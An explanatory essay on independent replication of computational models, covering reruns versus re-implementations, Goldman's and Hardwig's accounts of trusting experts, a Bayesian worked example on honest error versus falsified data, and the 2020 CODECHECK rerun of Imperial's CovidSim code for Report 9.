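# Independent replication as a reason to trust computational models, and its limits against deception

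## What is a computational model, and what can an outsider check about it?

A computational model is a set of assumptions and rules written as a computer program. Running the program shows what follows from them. Epidemiologists use such models to project infections, neuroscientists to study how cells signal, and hospital planners to estimate waiting times. Each rule may be simple enough to state in a sentence, but nobody can work out by hand the result of applying the rules many thousands of times.

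Most people who see a computational model's results cannot read its code and have little basis for judging its assumptions. One answer is that they should trust a model mainly when people who did not build it have obtained the same results. Replication here means any attempt by others to obtain a reported result again. Its value depends on which parts of the work the replicators redid and which they accepted from the original authors.

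### From observations to a conclusion

*Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes a program of the same name that simulates COVID-19 epidemics and is distinct from Imperial College London's CovidSim. Covasim is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individual units follow rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. Its units are simulated people, each with an age and a set of contacts. For each simulated day, the program calculates how likely each person's condition is to change, for example because a healthy person catches the virus or a critically ill one dies, and a random draw determines whether the change happens.

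A forecast from such a program depends on observations made outside the computer. A nurse takes a swab and a laboratory finds the virus. Other people and systems record the result, pass it on and add it to a total, which a modeler receives as data. The documented path of a piece of data from its first recording to its use in the model is its provenance. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure along this path in England, where files containing 15,861 positive tests did not pass from the laboratory system to the contact-tracing system between 25 September and 2 October 2020. Public Health England, the agency in charge, explained that some files had exceeded a maximum size and said that 15,841 cases were missing from the published daily counts, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file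 size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. England was then reporting about 8,200 cases a day, so the missing cases amounted to nearly two days' worth. A modeler who downloaded the totals that week had no easy way of knowing they were incomplete.

Covasim also relies on assumptions, such as the chance that an infectious person passes the virus to a given contact on a given day. The default is 0.016, which makes cases double roughly every four to six days if everyone has 20 contacts a day. Kerr and colleagues set this value by fitting the model to records from Washington and Oregon, and they warn that it is too low for New York City or Lombardy. Other assumptions have less evidence behind them. The evidence was mixed on whether infected people without symptoms are less contagious, and the team assumed by default that they are not.

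Fitting a model to past records in this way is calibration. The modeler looks for the parameter values that make the total mismatch between model and record as small as possible:

L = Σₛ Σₜ wₛ · f(dₛₜ, mₛₜ)

Here s is a type of count, such as cases or deaths, t is the day, d is the recorded count and m is the simulated one. The function f measures how far apart d and m are, and w is the weight the modeler gives each type of count. A small L is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kerr and colleagues acknowledge, many combinations of parameter values could produce the same records.

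The specification is the written description of all this, from which someone else could program the model. The code is the program itself, and the two can differ. Kerr and colleagues give the average time between catching the virus and becoming infectious as 4.6 days in their text and 4.5 in their list of default values. The difference is trivial, but anyone rebuilding Covasim from the paper alone would have to guess which number the program uses.

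The modeler then runs the code. Its random draws are determined by a starting number called a seed, so running it again with the same seed reproduces the same epidemic, while changing the seed changes the epidemic somewhat. Modelers therefore run the program many times with different seeds and report a range of results. Covasim's standard range leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of those results.

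Finally, someone draws a conclusion from the reported numbers. In November 2020, King County, which includes Seattle, was about to limit indoor dining and other activities. Kerr and colleagues calibrated Covasim to local records up to 14 November, estimated that the restrictions would cut transmission by 15%, and ran the model with eight sets of parameter values. They concluded that even these modest restrictions would stop the rise in cases, and that without them daily infections would have been about three times as high by the end of the year.

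### Four kinds of check

In a rerun, someone runs the authors' code on the same inputs and compares the output with the published numbers. Covasim's developers store their random seeds, so a rerun should give exactly the same output. With other models, small differences can be harmless, for example when many processors share a calculation and round their sums differently. A rerun also repeats any mistake in the code. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warns that the new results would then be "consistent but still incorrect".

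To re-implement a model, someone writes new code from the specification and compares its output with the published output. If the original programmers made a mistake in turning the specification into code, the two outputs should differ, unless the new code contains the same mistake. Some difference is normal when a simulation uses randomness, and deciding how much is too much takes a statistical test.

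A robustness check repeats the analysis with other defensible assumptions, parameters or methods. Someone could make symptomless carriers half as contagious in the King County runs and see whether cases still stop rising. A model can be re-implemented successfully and still fail a robustness check. Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018), in *Replicability or reproducibility*, discuss an attempt by the neuroscientist Tiina Manninen and colleagues to rebuild four models of astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons in the brain. Three of the papers lacked needed information, and two of those also had serious mistakes in their equations. The team obtained the fourth model's published results with the help of a later correction to its paper. But when they put in parameter values from one of the other models, which described the same phenomenon, the output was completely different.

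The remaining check is to test the model against data that nobody used to build or calibrate it. The King County forecast could be tested this way within weeks. Cases stopped rising, as Kerr and colleagues had projected. Deaths were higher than their central projection but within the forecast range, which was wide because the county had fewer than ten deaths a day. Their claim about what would have happened without the restrictions can never be tested this way, because the restrictions went ahead.

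| Check | Links under examination | Links taken over unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code to runs to reported numbers | Data, assumptions, correctness of the code, step to the conclusion |
| Re-implementation | Specification to code to reported numbers | Data, assumptions, step to the conclusion |
| Robustness check | The assumptions, parameters or methods that the checker varies | Data, every assumption left as it was, and the code if the checker reuses it |
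| Test against new data | Reported numbers and conclusion, as far as anyone can observe the outcome | Original data and individual assumptions, because the comparison covers only their joint result |

None of the checks in the table traces the data file back to the swab. A test against new data might raise suspicion about the old data, but a mismatch could equally come from any other link in the chain. Anyone who wants to know whether the records are genuine and complete has to examine their provenance separately. *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models* (Sargent, 1996) treats the validity of the data as a separate topic from the validity of the model.

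An outsider usually cannot carry out any of these checks, but can find out which ones someone has done, whose code and inputs they used, and whether they were a third party, meaning someone who neither built the model nor gains from its result.

### Verification and validation

Modelers divide their own checks into verification and validation. Verification checks that the program meets its specification, and validation checks that the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose.

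Covasim comes with a large set of automatic tests, which run 89% of the code in one version. One of them checks that a higher mortality rate leads to more simulated deaths. Such tests are a form of verification, and a program can pass them all and still be wrong about the world. The shortfall in projected deaths is probably an example. Kerr and colleagues attribute it to an assumption that infections would keep falling mainly on younger adults, as they had over the summer. The code implemented that assumption correctly. The model was good enough for the county's question, which was whether cases would stop rising, but it would have been less useful to a hospital planning for deaths.

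A program can also match the observations without following its description in the paper. Miłkowski and colleagues suspect that some published models fit well because of undiscovered bugs. In such cases, the fit is no evidence for the paper's theory.

Verification is easier than validation. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that people can verify a program with high confidence and that validation is the main obstacle. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, go further and call both impossible for models of natural systems. Part of their argument is that agreement with observation doesn't prove a model right, because a different model might have agreed as well. For example, many parameter combinations fit the same epidemic records. Oreskes and her colleagues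 accept that agreement confirms a model to a degree. Their objection therefore applies to anyone who takes "validated" to mean "true", but much less to anyone who takes it to mean "adequate for a purpose".

### Two words with opposite meanings

Researchers mostly call these checks "reproducibility" and "replicability", but they disagree about which is which. Miłkowski and colleagues call a model replicable if independent researchers can get the same output from the original code and data, and reproducible if they can recreate the model without the original code. The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, which Miłkowski and colleagues call replicability.

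Swapping the words does not quite translate one usage into the other. For the National Academies, replicability requires separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. A programmer who rewrites Covasim from its description and runs the new code on the same Seattle records has reproduced the model in Miłkowski and colleagues' sense. This has no obvious name under the National Academies' definitions, because the code is new but the data are the same.

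Miłkowski and colleagues took their convention from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Two years later the ACM swapped its two definitions to match usage outside computing (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It left older badges unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge from early 2020 and one from 2021 certify different things. Recent work on rerunning code tends to use the National Academies' definitions. *Learning from reproducing computational results* (Krafczyk, Shi and colleagues, 2021) adopts them and adds that reproducibility in this sense is not directly concerned with whether the science is correct. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* (Heather, Monks and colleagues, 2026) also uses "reproducibility" for regenerating published results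 from the original code and data, but it follows simulation specialists in calling repeated runs of one model with different seeds "replications".

The terms "rerun" and "re-implementation" avoid confusion, and "replication" below means either one. Repeated runs by the original authors do not count as replication, however many random seeds they use.

### Whether the two kinds of replication do different work

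Miłkowski and colleagues argue that reruns and re-implementations must be distinguished because they serve different functions and fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help the other and may even harm it.

According to Miłkowski and colleagues, a rerun shows that the program works and can catch slips such as a mistyped value in a published table. It fails when the code is missing, the underlying software has changed, or the authors kept poor records. Authors can prevent these failures by depositing everything, including code, data, software versions and seeds. A re-implementation can reveal hidden assumptions and bugs, and it fails mostly because the authors left something essential out of the paper. Providing more files does not solve that problem. In 2010 *The Journal of Neuroscience* stopped accepting supplementary material because reviewers had begun to ask for code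 and authors had sent more than the reviewers could assess. Miłkowski and colleagues want the paper to contain all the information needed to rebuild the model and nothing else, with the code in a public repository. They consider failed re-implementations a greater threat to scientific progress than failed reruns, which they see as a minor obstacle by comparison.

In practice, rerunning a model's code can also expose faults in its published description. Heather and colleagues report on their earlier attempt to rerun eight published healthcare simulations, which took up to 28 hours of troubleshooting per model and succeeded completely for only four. One of the main obstacles was that parameters in the paper differed from those in the code. Miłkowski and colleagues associate this kind of fault in the description with failed re-implementations.

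Miłkowski and colleagues also overstate what each check can show on its own. They write that a successful rerun shows that the program follows its specification, and cite the modelers William Rand and Uri Wilensky, who were writing about rebuilt models. Rerunning the same code only compares the program with itself, so it can't show this unless the authors have supplied scripts that check the program against its specification, a possibility Miłkowski and colleagues mention. They also write that a successful re-implementation contributes to validation. It may when the second team also tests the model against new observations, as they say researchers usually do, but then the validation comes from those observations. If two programs both treat symptomless carriers as fully contagious, their agreement doesn't show that the carriers are.

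Their ranking concerns the long-term progress of science, but a reader may want to know only whether to believe one published number. When a re-implementation gives a different answer, the new code may be wrong, the description may be incomplete, or the published numbers may never have come from the authors' program. Rerunning the authors' code can help tell these apart. If it produces the published numbers, the discrepancy must come from a difference between the two programs or from something the paper left out.

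## Why should a stranger's replication persuade someone who cannot judge the model?

Imagine that a hospital wants to close one of its two emergency departments and publishes a simulation in which the average wait at the other rises only to 41 minutes. A local resident wants to know whether to believe that number. She cannot read the code and knows nothing about modeling queues. Then a university team with no stake in the closure writes its own program from the published description and also gets 41 minutes. The resident understands the model no better than before, but she seems to have gained a reason to believe the number. The argument that she has runs as follows:

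1. People who lack expertise have to depend on people who have it.
2. They cannot directly assess the experts' reasons.
3. Nobody, however expert, can follow a large simulation's calculations step by step.
4. A person needs no expertise to learn that someone else obtained the same result.
5. A match is likely if the reported result is sound, and unlikely if it came from a slip or if someone invented it.
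6. Modelers who expect others to check their work have a stronger reason to be careful and honest.
7. Therefore, a successful replication gives a non-specialist a good reason to trust the result.

A reported result is "sound" here if the model described in the specification produces it from genuine inputs. A sound result can still be wrong about the hospital, for example if the model assumes that no patient gives up and goes home.

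The Works in Progress magazine essay *How trust undermines science* goes further than this conclusion, arguing that without replication "we are asked to simply trust." That would follow only if the other signs available to a non-specialist were much weaker than replication.

### Reasons that an outsider cannot assess

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists four ways a layperson may fall short of an expert. The layperson has not carried out the inquiry, may be unable to learn how, cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig, a philosopher, gives himself as an example. He believes relativity physics is correct but lacks the mathematics to read the books that support it.

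He argues that such a belief can still be rational if the resident has good reasons to think that the modelers have good reasons, even though she does not have the modelers' reasons. If she tried to settle the matter herself, her belief would probably be less well founded than if she deferred to them.

She could check the modelers by asking other experts, but Hardwig argues that this only extends her reliance on experts. Replication extends it too, since she now depends on the university team as well. But it changes what has to go wrong for her to be misled. One team's mistake or lie was enough before, whereas now the second team must also make the same mistake, inherit it from the first, or lie.

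Experts depend on each other in a similar way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. He also says that scientists don't repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems "fishy." Even people with direct access to the evidence can be deceived if they stop checking it. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, describes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after the colleague's exciting first results, and later learned that the colleague had made the data up.

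In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what second-hand reasons a layperson could have for believing one expert over another. He distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can judge. "The program handles ambulance arrivals correctly" is esoteric for the resident. "Two teams that do not work together both reported 41 minutes" is exoteric, or nearly so, though if the second team had reported 43 minutes, she would have needed someone to tell her whether that counted as a match.

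Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. Many claims from computational models never become checkable in this way. The 41-minute figure for the hospital can be checked if the closure goes ahead, but nobody can observe how many people would have caught COVID-19 without restrictions. For claims of the second kind, non-experts have to rely more on agreement between separate teams.

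### Calculations that nobody can follow

A sufficiently trained reader can go through a mathematical proof line by line, but Humphreys (2008) argues in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that people cannot follow most simulations in this way. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in detail.

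The hospital's model would be a modest example. With 200 patients a day, a simulated year contains 73,000 patients, each of whom can affect the wait of everyone behind them, and the modelers would run many years with different seeds. A programmer might understand every line of the code and still be unable to trace how the runs produced the figure of 41 minutes. Humphreys illustrates the problem with agent-based models. Their overall patterns often appear only when someone runs them, so a modeler may have no expectation to judge the output against.

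The modelers are therefore partly in the resident's position. They know far more about the assumptions and the code, but they too have to accept a calculation they haven't followed.

A replication can persuade someone who cannot judge the model, even though the second program is as opaque as the first. People who write programs separately will often make different mistakes, and different mistakes will usually lead to different numbers, so agreement between the programs is informative. A reader can see that the numbers agree without following either calculation. This reasoning is weaker to the extent that separate teams make the same mistakes, and experiments have found that they do so more often than chance would predict. A model's opacity alone also doesn't establish that such a reader needs a replication. Programmers can test parts of a program against cases with known answers, and some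 philosophers hold that trust can rest on reliable methods without any replication.

### Signs that people can manufacture

The resident could also judge the modelers by, for example, their job titles and how confidently they answer questions at a public meeting. Goldman allows that quick, smooth answers may be a sign that an expert has already thought through the objections. But he calls such signs problematic because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers demeanor especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial court systems.

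Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, describes how someone could exploit such signs deliberately. He draws on an influential model from empirical research on trust, in which people look for three qualities in a person they might rely on: ability, benevolence toward them, and moral integrity. They cannot investigate everyone at length, so they rely on quick signs of these qualities. Porter argues that manipulators can fake all three and so deceive people whose thinking has no serious flaws. A manipulator first persuades an audience that ignoring the subject would be risky, and then professes a devotion to truth. One of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's websites advertised "a strong bias for telling the truth," and the cult leader Keith Raniere called his method "Rational Inquiry."

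A dishonest modeler could also present impressive charts, a public-spirited purpose and a statement about transparency without anyone's help. A stranger's matching result is harder to fake because it depends on what the stranger does. Faking one is still possible, and there are at least three ways to try.

The modeler could choose a replicator who wants the same answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a gap this large is reason to ask who paid for a replication.

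A modeler could also commission many replications and announce only a success. If a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A match is much more convincing if the resident would also have heard about a failure.

Finally, Porter observes that manipulators guide their followers' own research toward sources that seem to confirm what the manipulators have said. A modeler can do something similar by supplying both the program and the data file and inviting everyone to run them, which seems open even though the modeler has already determined what people will find.

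### When agreement adds nothing

The value of a second opinion depends on how it was formed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing his followers agree, however many there are.

He makes the point precisely with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Let X be the team that reported a result and Y a second team that agrees with it. For someone who already knows what X reported, the value of Y's agreement is

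LR = P(Y agrees | X reported the result, and it is sound) ÷ P(Y agrees | X reported the result, and it is not sound)

where P means "the probability that" and the vertical bar means "given that." To update her opinion, the resident multiplies the odds that the result is sound by this ratio. If she started with odds of 3 to 2 and the ratio is 10, her new odds are 30 to 2.

A follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1. Their ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. The same is true of a less loyal follower who has a 40% chance of agreeing whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector."

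Y's agreement can add support if Y would be less likely to agree were X wrong, even if Y is not completely independent of X. According to Goldman, this can happen if Y reaches the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or starts from X's reasons but examines them critically enough that a flaw could have changed Y's mind. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people may assume experts are independent in this sense unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

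Hardwig holds that the layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert knows the subject, but not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" while accepting that experts depend on one another. If evidence for a claim is whatever is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false (a likelihood ratio above one), Almassi is right, and the university team's match can be evidence for the 41-minute figure even though the resident understands neither program.

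### A worked example

A result can be unsound in several ways, and a second team may be good at detecting one kind of flaw but unable to detect another. The following calculation therefore treats honest error and deceit separately. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for hospital models.

Before any replication, the resident assigns a probability of 0.6 to the result being sound, 0.3 to an honest error in the hospital's program, and 0.1 to deceit. She then considers how likely the university team would be to get 41 minutes in each case.

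If the result is sound, she puts the chance of a match at 0.8 rather than 1, because the published description may leave something out. In *Is Computational Biology a Reliable Science?*, Plesser, Nordlie and Gewaltig (2009) imagine a scientist, Bob, who builds a model himself from a paper by another scientist, Alice. They argue that other scientists can be assured her description is complete only if Bob gets her results. They know of a prominent neuroscience paper whose results depended crucially on a programming detail that its authors apparently thought insignificant, and nobody noticed this dependence for nearly a decade.

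If the hospital's programmers made an honest error, she puts the chance of a match at 0.05, because the university team would have to make an equivalent mistake.

For deceit, the chance depends on what the deceiver did. Suppose first that someone at the hospital simply made up the 41 minutes. The university team would match it only if the invented number happened to be close to what the model really produces, and the resident gives this a probability of 0.02. After a match, the probability that the result is sound is

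(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.48 ÷ 0.497 ≈ 0.97

Now suppose instead that the deceiver altered the records of patient arrivals to make the department look quieter than it was, and that the university team used the same records. Its program should then match as often as it would for a sound result, with probability 0.8:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.48 ÷ 0.575 ≈ 0.83

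| What the resident knows | Sound | Honest error | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any replication | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A re-implementation matched; deceit would mean invented output | 0.97 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |
| A re-implementation matched; deceit would mean falsified inputs | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| A rerun matched | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the deceit consists of falsified inputs, the match raises its probability from 0.10 to about 0.14. This happens because the match makes honest error very unlikely, and the probability that honest error loses is divided between the other two explanations, deceit and a sound model, in proportion to what they had before. A match has a probability of 0.8 under either of these, so the likelihood ratio between them is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. The university team's replication therefore cannot distinguish false data from true data, even though it is very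 good at detecting slips in the code.

Further re-implementations from the same records would leave the odds favoring a sound result over falsified inputs at 6 to 1, so the probability that the result is sound could never rise above 6/7, or about 0.86. At Duke University, outside reviewers working from false data approved a method for choosing cancer treatments. Re-implementation from the same records also fails to catch honest mistakes in the data. Anyone who had rebuilt an epidemic model with the English case counts of early October 2020, which omitted some cases, would have repeated the error.

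The resident would not know which kind of deceit to fear. With these numbers, a match makes deceit more probable only if she thinks more than about two thirds of deceivers falsify their inputs. The effect also depends on her initial suspicion. If she had started with probabilities of 0.4 for a sound result, 0.3 for honest error and 0.3 for deceit, a match would have raised the probability of a sound result to 0.94 if deceit meant invented output, but only to 0.56 if it meant falsified inputs. So a re-implementation that uses the modeler's data may give the least reassurance to the people who most doubt the modeler's honesty.

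The calculation is also sensitive to the chance of a shared error, a mistake that both programs contain. If two teams were likely to misread the specification in the same way, the chance of a match despite an honest error might be 0.3 instead of 0.05, and the first answer would fall from 0.97 to 0.84. The 0.8 chance of a match for a sound result matters less. Plesser and his colleagues report wide agreement in their field that many published simulation results cannot be obtained again, often not even by the original authors, so 0.8 may be too high. But halving it to 0.4 would only reduce the first answer from 0.97 to 0.93, because a match would still be much more likely for a sound result than for a faulty or invented one.

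The last row of the table supposes that the university team had only rerun the hospital's code on the hospital's files, and that a rerun matches with probability 0.95 in all three cases. The 0.95 then appears in every term of the calculation and cancels out:

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.6

The resident should believe exactly what she believed before. This assumes that a deceiver would have supplied a program that produces 41 minutes. A rerun could expose someone who had invented the number and had no program that produced it.

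### What the expectation of a check can do

Replication provides evidence about an existing result, but the prospect of it might also discourage carelessness and fraud beforehand. The resident could then start with lower probabilities of honest error and deceit, even for a model that nobody had yet checked.

Li (2026), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, gives a simple condition for when this works against fraud. Let p be the probability that someone scrutinizes a paper, π the probability that the scrutiny catches manipulation, B the benefit of publishing and S the penalty for getting caught. An author who cares only about expected gains will refrain from manipulation if

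pπS ≥ B(1 − pπ)

or, rearranged, if the overall chance of getting caught, pπ, is at least B ÷ (B + S). Suppose that someone checks one paper in 20 and catches half of the manipulated ones. The chance of getting caught is then 0.025, and the penalty would have to be at least 39 times as large as the benefit. Li concludes that deterrence fails when checks are rare or ineffective. A re-implementation may be less of a threat than it seems, because a failure to match looks much the same whether the author lied or made a mistake.

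*Scientific Auditing Firms* (2016) proposed creating organizations of full-time, independent scientists who would audit published research at random, to make it more likely that any given study is checked. Without such an arrangement, too few people are likely to do the work. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), which presents a tool for protecting the integrity of survey data, notes that exposing fraud brings researchers few professional benefits and can endanger their careers if the target is powerful.

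Evidence on whether scrutiny changes behavior is mixed, and it comes from economics rather than simulation. Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2023) examined 20,121 estimates from 24 economics journals and found that authors reported much less statistical significance after journals required them to share their data. But *P-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy* (2022), a study of 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 economics articles, found that such policies had no effect on p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The two studies used different measures, so both findings may be correct. Neither measured fraud, and a data-sharing rule makes checks possible but doesn't ensure that anyone carries them out.

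Regular replication could also improve research, even if it persuades no one, by making careless laboratories less successful than careful ones. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) models laboratories that compete by publishing. Low-effort laboratories had a clear advantage when nobody replicated anything, and effort still declined when laboratories could choose to replicate. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) models a policy under which an outside agency replicates a fixed share of all published studies. Good practice took over from a wider range of starting conditions when that share was larger. Both findings depend on the models' assumptions, but they suggest that replication works better as a routine imposed from outside than as something researchers do by choice.

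Even frequent checks deter only the deceit they can detect. In the worked example, the university team fails to match a sound result 20% of the time, and a result from falsified inputs just as often. A modeler who falsifies the arrival records therefore runs no greater risk from a re-implementation than an honest one. *Data-NoMAD* notes that ordinary replications assume nobody tampered with the data set, and that cheats can learn from past investigations. People familiar with one earlier case now know they can hide evidence of manipulation by exporting an Excel file to plain text before sharing it. If re-implementation became routine and nobody examined where the data came from, a determined deceiver would have good reason to falsify inputs instead of inventing outputs.

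## What does rerunning the authors' own code show?

In the hospital example, a successful rerun did not change the resident's probabilities, because a rerun repeats any faults in the code, and a careful deceiver supplies a program that produces the published number. A rerun matters more when people doubt that the authors' program produces the published number, or that it would produce the same number twice. In 2020, people raised both doubts about CovidSim, which the University of Cambridge called "arguably the most talked-about computational model of the COVID-19 pandemic."

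### The attack on Imperial's code

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which estimated deaths and demand for hospital beds under various restrictions. The estimates came from an agent-based model built on earlier work on pandemic influenza. It simulates about 70 million people who live in households and go to schools, universities and workplaces. The model projected up to half a million deaths in the UK if there were no restrictions.

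Lockdown followed soon after, and many people credited or blamed the report for it. Matt Keeling, who studies epidemics at the University of Warwick, calls this a myth in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, because many groups of modelers were advising the government. But the report was influential enough that outsiders wanted to see its program, which Imperial had not published. Daily Friend's *Why the secrecy* (2020), a South African opinion piece, described the program as a single file of 15,000 undocumented lines. Imperial then reworked it with help from Microsoft, the code-hosting company GitHub and a Royal Society initiative, and released the new version.

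Critics attacked the new version at once. Denim (2020) wrote *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* under the name "Sue Denim", as a programmer with 30 years' experience, some of it at Google. Daily Friend reported that she called the program "SimCity without the graphics" and said serious bugs made it non-deterministic. The headline of a press report copied into a weather forum thread, *Corona virus* (2020), included the phrases "totally unreliable" and "buggy mess".

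Non-determinism was the most serious of these charges. Two runs of CovidSim with the same seed should have produced the same epidemic, and critics said they did not. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, treats complaints about the program's style as superficial in a sense and this one as more fundamental. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had found an example. CovidSim builds a network that assigns members of each household to schools and workplaces, and it can save that network to a file. The researchers made two runs that differed only in that the second loaded the network saved by the first, and the results were "quite different." One of the developers later provided a fix.

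The developers also replied that the model was stochastic, meaning it involves chance. This is a partial defense, since someone who averages over many runs may not care much whether any one of them repeats exactly. But when a program gives different answers to identical inputs, its programmers have trouble telling whether a difference comes from a new bug or from chance.

### What Eglen ran

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, had co-founded CODECHECK the year before. A codechecker runs the code and data behind a paper and issues a public certificate if they reproduce the results. Nüst and Eglen (2021) describe 25 such checks in *CODECHECK*. The certificate for Report 9, number 2020-010 (CODECHECK, 2020), appeared on 29 May 2020.

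Eglen used the reworked public code. Imperial supplied the input files, the random seeds, scripts to carry out and summarize the runs, and its own output for comparison. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon (2020) write in *CovidSim Report 9* that the package covers the report's main UK runs.

Imperial College London's instructions for the package start with a script that creates the simulated population and the network of households, schools and workplaces. Further scripts simulate each combination of restrictions ten times with different random draws and average the results. Two more condense the averages into summary files, and a spreadsheet turns these into the report's tables. The output matches Imperial's only if the user keeps the supplied seeds, makes exactly ten runs and splits the work among eight threads, or streams of calculation that run at the same time. Eglen reran all the simulations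 on a high-performance computer in Cambridge with help from a colleague, Kacper Kornet.

He then compared his summary files with those Ferguson had generated from the same public code, and they were identical. He also compared his results with the numbers in Report 9 and found "small variations (mostly under 5%)." Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes both comparisons from the certificate and gives three reasons for the variations. Report 9 had used one run where the new procedure averages ten, the population data came from a slightly different source, and the programmers had changed the code to make it deterministic.

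The first comparison was a strict rerun, and it established that the released package does on someone else's computer what Imperial said it does. The second compared two programs, so Imperial's announcement uses the word "reimplementation." But the new program was a reworking of the old code, led by the original team, and was not written from a specification. A mistaken equation could easily have passed from the old version into the new one.

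Even so, the second comparison is some evidence that the bugs fixed during the rework had not seriously distorted Report 9. If they had, the repaired program should have produced very different numbers, and it did not. John Carmack, a video game developer who helped with the rework, attributed this to the bugs being "generally in paths that weren't enabled or hit," meaning that they were mostly in parts of the program that the runs did not use.

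### Which criticisms the rerun answered

For the public version, Eglen's result refutes the charge that nobody could get the same output twice. Imperial College London's *COVID sim*, the program's public documentation, guarantees repeatable output only for a fixed number of threads and fixed seeds, and Eglen got it under those conditions. The rerun doesn't show that the original program's output was repeatable in March, because the rework had removed one source of variation by building the network with one thread instead of several at once.

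Wouter Edeling, of the Dutch research institute CWI, and colleagues in Britain, the Netherlands and Poland managed to run the original program and got exactly the results in Report 9, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The results differed on a Linux computer, and the team did not pursue the matter because Imperial no longer supported that version. Their experience supports both sides of the dispute, because Imperial's published numbers had come from its program and were not invented, but the program was as fragile as its critics said.

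The complaint that the code was unreadable was separate from whether it could be rerun. Another complaint in Communications of the ACM was that the modelers had buried assumptions in the code, where outsiders had to search for them. A rerun could not help with that either, because someone who reruns a program accepts every assumption in it, including those they don't know about.

Eglen did not claim that his check showed CovidSim was correct. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020), for a different Imperial study, includes the scheme's notice that a codecheck "does not check whether the original computation analysis is correct." The University of Cambridge also pointed out that he had not reviewed the epidemiology in CovidSim. Anyone who read only the headline that a Cambridge researcher had confirmed the model's reproducibility could easily have missed this.

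### The same program in other hands

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), four physicists at the University of Edinburgh, used the public code to find out what ministers could have learned from the model in March. They ran it with Imperial's input files and the original seeds, averaged ten runs, and obtained essentially the same tables as Report 9. Different random draws changed total deaths by around 5% and moved the peak of infections by about five days. Differences of the size Eglen saw are therefore mostly what chance alone would produce.

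They then looked into an odd result that Report 9 had printed without much explanation. In the model, closing schools on top of other measures increased the number of deaths. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (2020), the model projects 177,000 deaths in the first wave and 262,000 in total if people with symptoms stay at home, their households quarantine, and people over 70 keep their distance from others, with these measures starting after 100 intensive care cases. Adding school closures cuts the first wave to 75,000 deaths but raises the total to 357,000. With schools closed, far fewer young people have become immune by the time all the measures end a few months later, and a later wave reaches the old.

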